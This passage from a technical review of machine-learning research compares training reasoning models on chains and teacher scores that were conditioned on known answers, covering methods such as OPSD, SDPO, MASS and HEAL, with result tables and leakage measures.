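Eight models is a small sample for this claim, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Six of the table's eight rows come from single training runs. Lee and colleagues also excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, whose answer-first rate rose by 45.5 points. Both of its students fell below 5% accuracy and produced rambling output until they reached the length limit, so the difference between them meant nothing. The relation may therefore not hold for models that react to a hint more strongly than those in the table. Within that range, the relation gives developers a warning sign that is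 easy to check.

### Other teachers and other tasks

In these experiments each model learned from its own chains, so a weakness in the student could be mistaken for a fault in the data. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on chains from other model families. It scored 14.8 points lower on MATH-500 after training on Llama-Nemotron-8B's hinted chains than after training on that teacher's answer-blind chains. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the gap was 10.2 points. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 6.9 points on average when it learned from Qwen3-8B's hinted chains, but that average is a rough guide at best, because the three runs gave losses of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

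The loss also appeared in programming. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning and code for short Python problems, with and without a reference solution in the prompt. They kept only responses whose code passed its tests, which left 379 problems with reasoning from both conditions.

On MBPP+, a test with similar problems, the student trained on hinted chains solved 58.8%, compared with 68.3% for the answer-blind student. The gap was similar on HumanEval+, another programming test, but too uncertain to be conclusive. Copying again began early, with a fragment of the reference solution appearing word for word in the first fifth of 13.0% of the hinted chains and 1.3% of the answer-blind ones. Even when the final code passes its tests, the reasoning before it may have started from a solution the student will not have.

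Training on hinted chains did not clearly lower scores on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student trained on hinted chains scored 40.2% and the answer-blind student 37.6%. On questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, they scored 54.0% and 54.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited to tasks where the model must derive an answer instead of selecting one.

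That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because both students had trained only on mathematics. A bad habit learned from mathematics chains did not spread to multiple-choice questions. The experiment did not test the effect of training a student on hinted rationales for multiple-choice questions, the kind of training GPT-J received in STaR.

### Why hints helped GPT-J

Lee and colleagues also ran a version of STaR's procedure. They trained one student only on correct chains that the model wrote without seeing the answer, and another on those chains plus chains written with the answer as a hint for the problems the model had failed.

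| Model | Hinted share of the larger training set | Answer-blind chains only | With hinted chains added | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 1.5 |

The hints did add new problems to the training set here, but accuracy still fell. If the loss had grown from the main experiment in proportion to the share of hinted chains, it would have been about 7.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The actual losses were smaller, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the new problems made up for part of the harm. The evidence is thin, however, because the Qwen3-8B figures come from one run and the 1.5-point loss for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is an average of two runs. That model's answer-blind scores varied by three points between runs in the main experiment.

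Much of the contrast with STaR probably comes from how capable each model was before the experiment. With a few worked examples, GPT-J correctly answered 36.6% of CommonsenseQA questions, so it had little skill to lose and could learn a lot from any text that showed it how to approach a question. Qwen3-8B already solved 95% of MATH-500, and its developers had trained it extensively in reasoning.

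R1-Distill-Qwen-7B falls between them. Its score rose from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on hinted chains alone, so a developer who checked only those two scores would conclude that hinted chains help. Training on answer-blind chains for the same problems raised its score to 89.7%. STaR's published comparisons could not have revealed this kind of loss.

The amount and type of hinted text also differed. Hinted rationales made up about a tenth of STaR's final CommonsenseQA data, and each was two or three sentences long. Rationales this short have little room for a derivation that the model could skip by stating the answer early.

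The case for hints is strongest when a model cannot solve the training problems at all. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *ExPO*, using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues adapted. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Before training, Zhou and colleagues had the model explain the correct answer, then added a term to the training objective that makes this explanation more likely.

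The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, on problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the share of test problems it solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 91% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with human-written solutions | 95% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with hinted explanations | 96% | 76% | 23% |

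The untrained model solved only 9% of the hardest problems even with 128 attempts, so the model seems to have learned something from the hinted explanations that it would not have found with more attempts. Zhou and colleagues think the hinted explanations worked better than the human solutions because they were closer to how the model already writes. In one example, the human solution to 9!/8! cancels the terms in one line, while the model's explanation defines a factorial, notes that 9! = 9 × 8! and then divides.

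Zhou and colleagues' method also gives the student model practice that Lee and colleagues' students did not have. Throughout training, the model keeps attempting problems without the answer and learns from the results, which should weaken any habit that works only with a hint. Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument for why flawed explanations need not ruin the model, and suggest reducing the influence of these explanations as training goes on. But they did not compare hinted explanations with answer-blind ones for the same problems. Their experiment shows that hints can be better than nothing, or than human solutions, but not whether they are better than the answer-blind explanations Lee and colleagues recommend.

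Answer-blind chains are not always available, so Lee and colleagues could compare them directly with hinted chains only on problems that Qwen3-8B had solved unaided. For harder problems, a fair comparison would need answer-blind chains from a stronger model or from a very large number of attempts, and none of these studies included one. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A larger model might write hinted chains that look more like genuine derivations, or it might state the answer even earlier. Measuring its answer-first rate would be a simple way to find out.

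## Training on scores from a teacher that sees the answer

Lee and colleagues' weaker students copied text from a writer that had the answer in its prompt. On-policy self-distillation avoids this because the student writes its own attempt and the teacher only scores it. The teacher is a copy of the student that can see a reference solution.

### How the scoring works

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced a version called OPSD in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. They prompt the teacher to read the reference solution and then solve the problem in its own way, and they keep the teacher unchanged throughout training. The loss is the average KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities.

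If *x* is the problem, *h* the reference solution and *s*ₜ the student's text before token *t*, the loss for an attempt of *T* tokens is

L = (1/*T*) Σₜ KL(*p*(· | *x*, *h*, *s*ₜ) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *s*ₜ)).

One of the paper's examples asks for the derivative of 3*x*² + 2*x* − 5 at *x* = 2. The teacher's prompt adds that the derivative is 6*x* + 2, which gives 14. Suppose the student has written "6*x* +" and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 of being 2 and 0.4 of being 5, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss at that position is

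0.95 log(0.95 / 0.6) + 0.05 log(0.05 / 0.4) ≈ 0.33,

and training reduces it by making 2 more likely.

Unlike STaR without hints, this method also lets the student learn from its failed attempts. The teacher writes no rationale, but *h* still affects all of its probabilities, so the label still conditions the training and the information gap remains. Zhao and colleagues describe the teacher as rationalising a known solution, which they expect to be easier than finding one.

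### Gains in the founding papers

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions. The table gives average accuracy. "Best" means the highest score at any point in training.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, best | OPSD, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
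| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

OPSD needed one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000. The smallest model clearly improved, but after 100 steps Qwen3-4B's performance was almost back to its starting level.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces a similar method, SDPO. Its teacher sees a successful attempt by the same model or, for code, the error message from a failed program. In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the code set the end of the range.

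SDPO scored 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 41.2%. Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned a student on the informed teacher's successful solutions. That student scored 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, so scoring the student's own text seems better than having the student copy the teacher's.

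### Lost expressions of uncertainty

SDPO's responses were also much shorter, which Hübotter and colleagues consider a benefit. They describe words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" as filler. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that words expressing uncertainty are often useful. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varying amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time, and counted how often it used ten such words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

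| Added to the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the thinking that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the drop in uncertainty words, because the model's rate of using them also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens without help to fewer than five with the full solution.

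Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each extreme kind, answer-blind and hinted. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the answer-blind responses and to 20.2% with the hinted ones. On MATH-500, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. These results support Lee and colleagues' finding, although the hinted responses were also about six times shorter.

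Training on the teacher's scores also made the model worse. Kim and colleagues used SDPO to train the same model on a large set of mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. Performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Training with GRPO slightly improved performance on both. Removing the thinking from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller, but the student still did worse than before training.

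Kim and colleagues tested whether losing the uncertainty words was itself harmful by penalising the ten words during GRPO training, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is evidence that losing the words reduces accuracy, but penalising any ten common words might disrupt the model's writing, so a penalty on ten equally common neutral words would be a useful control.

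*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reports a related experiment. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 800 of its own correct responses without expressions of uncertainty cut its AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 6.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

Kim and colleagues think SDPO looked better in the original experiments because the test problems were more familiar. The LiveCodeBench experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, though the test included some additional checks of the code. The chemistry test used new questions of the same six types as the training questions. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between one and 512 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly did well on small training sets, with responses up to eight times shorter. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, however,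 it hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. A student apparently needs to express doubt on some kinds of problem even if it can solve the kind it has practised without doing so.

### Why the teacher marks down "wait"

The teacher's advice about a token is

log *p*(token | *x*, *h*, *s*) − log *p*(token | *x*, *s*),

which is positive if the solution makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. A writer says "wait" when a step may be wrong or another approach may be better. The reference solution settles most such questions, so the teacher has less reason to continue with that word.

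The student still has those questions on an unseen case. Suppose its first line of reasoning is right 60% of the time and stopping to check corrects half of the failures, so it solves 80% of problems. A teacher with the solution can skip the check and still be right, but a student that learns to skip it solves only 60%.

This argument does not explain everything, because an ideal teacher would make "wait" more likely just after a mistake. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) compared how two teachers scored the same text. In an attempt that ended in the wrong answer, the teacher with the solution marked down both words of "But wait", by 1.96 and 4.97. In an attempt that ended correctly, it marked down one "but" by 12.70, which means it gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. The teacher without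 the solution generally favoured such words.

The students' outputs changed in line with the teachers' scores. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after training with the uninformed teacher, and 2.54 times after training with the informed one.

### Harm to thinking models

Kaur and colleagues used OPSD to train five models that deliberate at length before answering. All five did worse on the three competitions that Zhao and colleagues had used. The largest loss was in Qwen3-1.7B, which fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. They also tried a larger teacher for this model, with and without access to the solution.

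| Teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, problem and solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, problem and solution | 30.8% |

The two Qwen3-8B rows isolate the effect of the solution, which turned a gain of two points into a loss of about two.

Performance dropped mainly when the models had a high token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the students often did as well as before or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With 32,000 or more, they usually did worse. The teacher also wrote much shorter solutions when it had the reference solution, but it remained accurate, and the students learned its brevity more reliably than its accuracy.

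Zhao and colleagues had reported a gain for Qwen3-1.7B with problems from the same dataset. The results probably differ partly because their student models wrote the training attempts with thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, its score stayed at about 59%, compared with 53.2% with thinking on. Zhao and colleagues also capped how much any single token could contribute to the loss, because differences over stylistic words outweighed differences over mathematics. According to Kaur and colleagues, a later version of OPSD does not score deliberation words.

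Kaur and colleagues also measured how often forks occur, meaning positions where even the most likely next token has a probability below 25%. Adding the full solution cut the median share of positions that are forks from about 8.3% to 3.5% in a thinking model, but hardly changed it in a model that answers more directly. This may explain why direct models are less vulnerable, though they do not claim to have shown that losing forks causes the drop in accuracy.

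### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A student can become more accurate on average while finding fewer different solutions. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) measured this with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. They trained Qwen3-8B on science questions, using the model's own correct attempts as the teacher's demonstrations.

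| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Self-distillation, three teachers with different demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% |

Robert and Qader write in their review that self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% and lowered pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. But the 83.6% comes from the model trained with GRPO, so the table compares two training methods and does not show that self-distillation reduced the original model's diversity.

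The reason for the difference is that a teacher favours attempts that resemble its demonstration, and a demonstration drawn from the student's successes will usually show the student's favourite method. If *d* is the demonstration and *r* an attempt, Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the ideal student under their objective writes *r* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*r* | *x*) exp( (1 / (1 + β)) × average of log[*p*(*r* | *x*, *d*) / *p*(*r* | *x*)] ),

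where the average is over demonstrations and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a student solves a geometry problem with coordinates 75% of the time and with similar triangles 25% of the time, always correctly. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods equally, so its optimum keeps the three-to-one ratio. Suppose also that a teacher shown a coordinate solution gives coordinates a probability of 95% and triangles 5%, while a teacher shown a triangle solution gives coordinates 30% and triangles 70%. With β = 0, the formula raises the share of coordinate solutions to 88%. Further rounds could raise it more, because more of the demonstrations would then use coordinates. OPSD measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which would give the plain average of the teachers' probabilities, or 79% for coordinates.

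Relying on one usual method becomes a problem when that method fails, though it may not matter to a user who wants one answer to a familiar question. In another experiment, models had to find paths through small networks in which some routes were shorter and easier than others. Self-distilled models learned the easy routes and failed on a harder test that required a wider range of routes. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from other models did not solve the problem.

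### What to put in the teacher's prompt

A developer can give the teacher less than a complete solution, or a different kind of help. For the derivative problem, the options might look like this.

| Privileged information | Example |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 14 |
| Worked solution | The derivative is 6*x* + 2, so the value at 2 is 14 |
| Partial trace | The derivative is 6*x* + 2 |
| Hints | Differentiate each term, then substitute 2 for *x* |
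| Step-by-step critique | The student's own working, with 6*x* + 5 corrected to 6*x* + 2 and 17 to 14 |

Robert and Qader summarise two direct comparisons. One, *DOPD* (Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested five options on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Students scored 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when it had the final answer and 71.3 when it had hints that named the steps without carrying them out. The teacher was a stronger model than the student, so the results may not apply to self-distillation.

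In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. The student scored 5.27 points higher than when the teacher had a worked solution, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly at the mistakes, while the worked solution changed them throughout the attempt, including where the student was right. But the critique came from an additional model, which may have contributed its own knowledge.

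For partial traces, Robert and Qader cite a method that shows one teacher the first half of the reasoning and another the whole solution. The student follows the first teacher plus 60% of the difference between the two. This method reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20%.

The evidence conflicts on whether showing the teacher only the final answer harms the student. Yu and colleagues found that it did, but Kaur and colleagues found that it did less harm than showing the full solution and left the student close to where it started. One explanation is that when the teacher is a copy of the student, it still has to work out how to reach an answer such as "14", so seeing the answer changes its scores little. A stronger teacher may be able to reconstruct the whole solution from the answer, and would then need to deliberate no more than if the solution had been in the prompt.

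Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it on its own, much like the zero-information condition for imitation. They rank the final answer as the riskiest kind to provide, but admit that the evidence only partly supports their ranking. They found no study that compares all the main kinds under self-distillation with the same models and tests. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists other kinds, such as general skills extracted from earlier attempts. A note on how to check a derivative, unlike an answer such as 14, would be useful for many unseen problems.

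### Hiding parts of the solution

*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) objects that, in the standard method, one complete reference solution determines the teacher's advice at every position. Using several different solutions would reduce the influence of each, but verified solutions are hard to obtain. In *MASS*, Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026) instead make several incomplete copies of one solution.

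1. Divide the solution into pieces at its punctuation marks.
2. Make at least two copies and hide a random selection of pieces in each.
3. Have the teacher score the student's attempt once with each copy, and average the probabilities.
4. Give less weight to positions where the copies lead to very different advice.
5. Adjust which pieces to hide, according to how much hiding each one affects the advice.

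If we omit one further term, the weight in the fourth step is *S* / (*S* + *V*), where *S* is the size of the correction implied by the average and *V* is the expected error from using only a few copies. The weight is close to one when the correction is large and the copies agree on it.

For the derivative problem, one copy might hide 6*x* + 2 and another the final 14. Liu and colleagues tested whether averaging over such copies made the teacher score an unseen correct solution more favourably. Hiding pieces in a single copy made little difference, but averaging over several copies helped considerably.

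| Model | Before training | OPSD | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3% | 63.1% | 68.1% |

These results are averages over the same three competitions. OPSD's accuracy peaked early and then declined, while MASS's continued to rise. The use of uncertainty words fell steadily under OPSD but dipped slightly and then recovered under MASS. MASS reduces the teacher's dependence on the one solution but doesn't supply a second method, because all the copies still come from that solution.

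Comparisons between papers are risky. Each competition has only 30 problems, and Robert and Qader warn that changing one answer moves a score by more than three points. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points. Averaging 12 or 16 attempts per problem, as these studies did, reduces the noise but does not make the problems more representative. Before any training, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.8% in Zhao and colleagues' tests, 63.5% in Kaur and colleagues' and 66.0% in Liu and colleagues'. That spread is as large as many of the reported effects. Some AIME 2024 problems were probably in the models' original training data.

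Robert and Qader also object to the field's reliance on small Qwen models, whose scores can rise even when the training signal is random. The few results from OLMo models differ in size and sometimes in direction. OPSD lowered OLMo-7B-Think's score by only 0.8 points in Kaur and colleagues' experiment, and Liu and colleagues recorded a gain of 1.8 points for OLMo-7B. The difference in diversity, however, was larger for OLMo than for Qwen. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reached a pass@16 of 84.0% with GRPO and 75.5% with self-distillation from one demonstration.

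## Ways of using a known answer that do less harm

A developer sometimes has a good answer but no answer-blind rationale that reaches it. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B attempt each AIME 2025 problem 64 times without seeing the answer, and every attempt failed on about 13% of the problems. In other tasks, such as writing a short story, no checker can verify success. A specialist's opinion on an X-ray may likewise be the best answer available even if nobody can prove it right. The developer still wants a rationale in these cases, because the student must write new stories or read new X-rays by itself.

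Remedies that worked on easier problems may not work on harder ones. Lee and colleagues tested their derive-first instruction and early-answer filter only on problems the model could already solve. Importance weights are also very unreliable for long texts.

In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the thinking behind finished pieces of writing. They collected about 16,000 prompts with good responses, including stories that forum users had voted for, and searched for a plan that could have led to each response.

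1. Have a model draft a step-by-step plan.
2. Show the model the finished text and ask for several more detailed versions of one step, without copying from the text.
3. Keep the version that makes the finished text most probable.
4. Repeat with the other steps until the text is probable enough or the allowed rounds run out.

A student model with eight billion parameters, trained on these plans and texts along with public reasoning data, scored 87.5 on a test of story continuation and similar writing. It scored 84.5 when trained on the first drafts of the plans instead, so the search seems to have helped. With only the public data, which mostly covers mathematics, code and science, it scored 73.7, but that version lacked the texts as well as the plans. Language models graded the results, and Wang and colleagues did not train a student model on plans written for the same prompts without seeing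 the answer.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues also studied open-ended questions. They took 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots on the website LMArena, and had Qwen3-Max write an answer to each and repeatedly improve it. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, was then given the answers and wrote rationales for them. Peng and colleagues measured how much the rationales depended on the answers in three ways.

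Suppose the question *x* is "What should I plant in a shady corner?" and the answer *y* is "Plant ferns and hostas." The rationale *r* is "The corner gets little sun, so ferns would do well."

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that appears in the rationale. It ignores common words such as "and", ignores words already in the question, and gives rare words more weight:

lexical = Σ idf(*w*) min(*n*ᵣ(*w*), *n*ᵧ(*w*)) / Σ idf(*w*) *n*ᵧ(*w*).

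Here *n*ᵣ(*w*) and *n*ᵧ(*w*) are the number of times the word *w* occurs in the rationale and the answer, and idf(*w*) is larger for rarer words. "Plant" is in the question, so the score covers only "ferns" and "hostas". The rationale contains one of them, so if they are equally rare, the score is 0.5.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the rationale's next token is to predict for a model that can see the answer. If H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, then

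trajectory = average over *t* of [H(next token | *x*, *r* before *t*) − H(next token | *x*, *y*, *r* before *t*)].

After "so", a model without the answer might split its probability equally among four words, an entropy of two bits. With the answer, it might split it equally between two, an entropy of one bit. That position would add the difference, one bit, to the average. To save time, Peng and colleagues checked only five positions in each rationale.

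Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the rationale helps a model predict the answer. If ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, then

probabilistic = [ℓ(*y* | *x*, *r*) − ℓ(*y* | *x*)] / −ℓ(*y* | *x*),

with results below zero counted as zero. If the rationale raises ℓ from −4 to −3, the score is 0.25.

As with tests for label leakage, sound reasoning can also produce a high score on this last measure, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues deliberately search for plans that score well on nearly the same measure. The score is therefore most useful for comparing rationales of similar quality.

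### Hiding the answer or planning without it

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer to keep the answer out of the rationale. Peng and colleagues' suppression prompt repeats three times that the explanation must not reveal or hint at the solution. A stronger version adds that a writer who leaks it will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

Their own method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has the writer make an abstract plan first. Each line of the plan has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "retrieve" or "evaluate", and describes an operation without giving its result. A skeleton for the garden question might be:

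1. Plan: identify the growing conditions.
2. Retrieve: recall plants that tolerate them.
3. Evaluate: check how much care those plants need.

The writer then expands the skeleton into a full rationale. The table gives rescaled scores, on which lower means less dependence on the answer.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
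| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but made the writing depend more on the answer from step to step. The skeleton reduced all three scores. The trajectory score is rescaled so that zero is the average for answer-blind rationales and 50 is the median of the four prompts. Before rescaling, the average entropy gap was 0.315 for the neutral prompt, 0.347 for the stronger suppression prompt and 0.228 for the skeleton, compared with 0.023 for answer-blind rationales. Rationales written from a skeleton were therefore still much closer to ordinary hinted ones than to answer-blind ones.

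One reason is that the writer sees the answer at both stages. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much the skeleton can reveal about the answer. Each tag is one of eight, so it conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the tags in a ten-line skeleton convey at most 30 bits. The descriptions and the number of lines can reveal more. The proof does not cover the second stage, when the writer can consult the answer again. A stricter method would hide the answer at that stage, but Peng and colleagues did not test it.

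Some of the improvement may come from the skeleton prompt's many other instructions. One of these, to build towards the conclusion gradually, resembles Lee and colleagues' derive-first instruction.

### Is suppression like trying not to think of a white bear?

Peng and colleagues explain the failure of suppression by analogy with ironic process theory in psychology. According to this theory, people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model told to hide an answer might likewise have to keep track of it.

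The evidence for this explanation is weak. On Qwen3-8B, suppression raised the trajectory score only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with the threats. An earlier measure had also seemed to show an ironic increase, but most of that increase disappeared when Peng and colleagues compared the scores with an answer-blind baseline, and they replaced the measure. They call the explanation a hypothesis and list predictions for others to test, such as that suppression will make the model attend more to the answer.

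Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested a similar idea. They gave models requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to include or avoid a white bear, and tried to detect the concept in the models' internal activity. It was much easier to detect when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt didn't mention it, but generally easiest when the prompt asked for it. A true white-bear effect would make the forbidden concept the easiest to detect. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that forbidden concepts did rebound immediately after the instruction, and more strongly after long or related distracting text. However, repetition helped the models suppress them.

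The higher trajectory scores may have a simpler explanation. A writer who must not name ferns might instead describe plants with feathery leaves, and a model that knows the answer can easily predict that description. Asking a writer to hold back the answer can still help, since Lee and colleagues' derive-first instruction did so and recovered most of the lost accuracy in mathematics.

### What the students learned

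Peng and colleagues then trained students on rationales for 100,000 LMArena questions. They also fine-tuned a large model to write skeletons and rationales more reliably, and trained more students on its output. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard contains difficult, open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts through a long conversation.

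| Training rationales | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The hinted rationales may not have caused the fall from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME. The training questions contained little that resembled competition mathematics, and fine-tuning a reasoning model on 100,000 chat questions might make it worse at mathematics however the rationales were written. The AIME comparison does not include a student trained on answer-blind rationales for the same questions, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

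The differences between the trained students are more informative, because all of them learned from the same kind of chat questions. The prompted skeleton beat the neutral prompt on all four tests, but its gain on AIME was equivalent to only two of the 30 problems. The larger gains in the last row also depend on the fine-tuned writer, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The published training objective for those students includes the answer among their inputs, so they are not a clean test of learning to reason without it.

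The skeleton's structure seems to matter. The ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2 when Peng and colleagues had the fine-tuned writer mix the skeleton into the reasoning instead of completing it first, and to 55.8 when they removed the tags.

A smaller experiment with 16,000 questions tested whether working backward from a polished answer was worthwhile. Attempts that Qwen3-Max-Preview made without seeing the answer led to an ArenaHard score of 45.2, and choosing the best of three attempts raised it to 46.7. Neutral hinted rationales led to a score of 44.0, so with a strong model, ignoring the known answers worked better than using them this way. Skeleton-guided rationales led to 48.2, which was 1.5 points above the best-of-three attempts. With Kimi2.5 as teacher and evaluator, that lead shrank to 0.4 points.

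### More attempts, smaller problems and repairs

A developer who can't get an ordinary answer-blind rationale has several options.

| Option | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| More answer-blind attempts | Computing time, which grows as successes get rarer | Problems the model never solves, and tasks without a checker |
| Easier or smaller problems | Finding them, or supplying answers to each part | Whether the student can combine the parts |
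| Skeleton first | A longer prompt and more text per case | The writer still sees the answer |
| Hinted repair with a filter | Extra attempts, and scoring every step | Faulty rationales that pass the filter |
| Commitment before the label is revealed | Annotators' time, and disagreements to settle | Cases in which nobody finds the answer |

More attempts help most when success is uncommon but not extremely rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 47% with 64 attempts and 72% with 128. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same doubling raises the chance only from 6% to 12%.

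Splitting a problem can save far more. Suppose a problem has two independent parts, and the model solves each one time in 20. It will solve both in one attempt in 400. If the developer can check the parts separately, about 20 attempts at each will be enough on average. But this requires an answer to each part, and an essay or a medical opinion may not divide into parts that have their own answers.

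Zhang and colleagues combine hints with answer-blind work. When Qwen3-32B almost never solves a problem, their method, HEAL, repairs its failed attempts.

1. Look through the first third of a failed attempt for the step where the model's uncertainty rises most sharply.
2. Keep the text before that step and discard the rest.
3. Show the model the answer and have it continue from there.
4. Keep continuations that reach the correct answer, then filter out those that appear to jump to it.

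The beginning of each repaired rationale is therefore answer-blind. The filter gives each step a suspicion ratio,

suspicion = perplexity of the step / (answer uncertainty after the step + 0.01),

where perplexity is high when the model finds the step surprising, and answer uncertainty is the negative log probability of the correct answer. A routine step with a perplexity of 2 that leaves an uncertainty of 3 scores about 0.7. A surprising announcement of the answer, with a perplexity of 20 and a remaining uncertainty of 0.1, scores about 182. Each rationale receives the score of its most suspicious step, ignoring the last two, where stating the answer is normal. The filter discards the top fifth.

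A brilliant step can also be surprising and make the answer obvious, as the opening of the windmill solution might. Zhang and colleagues recognise this risk and found that discarding more than a fifth made results worse.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 919 older AIME problems, with these results.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 answer-blind attempts per problem | 32.9% | 49.3% |
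| 128 answer-blind attempts per problem | 35.6% | 50.8% |
| 30 to 260 answer-blind attempts, with more for harder problems | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Easier problems first | 36.5% | 51.7% |
| HEAL without the filter | 42.1% | 54.2% |
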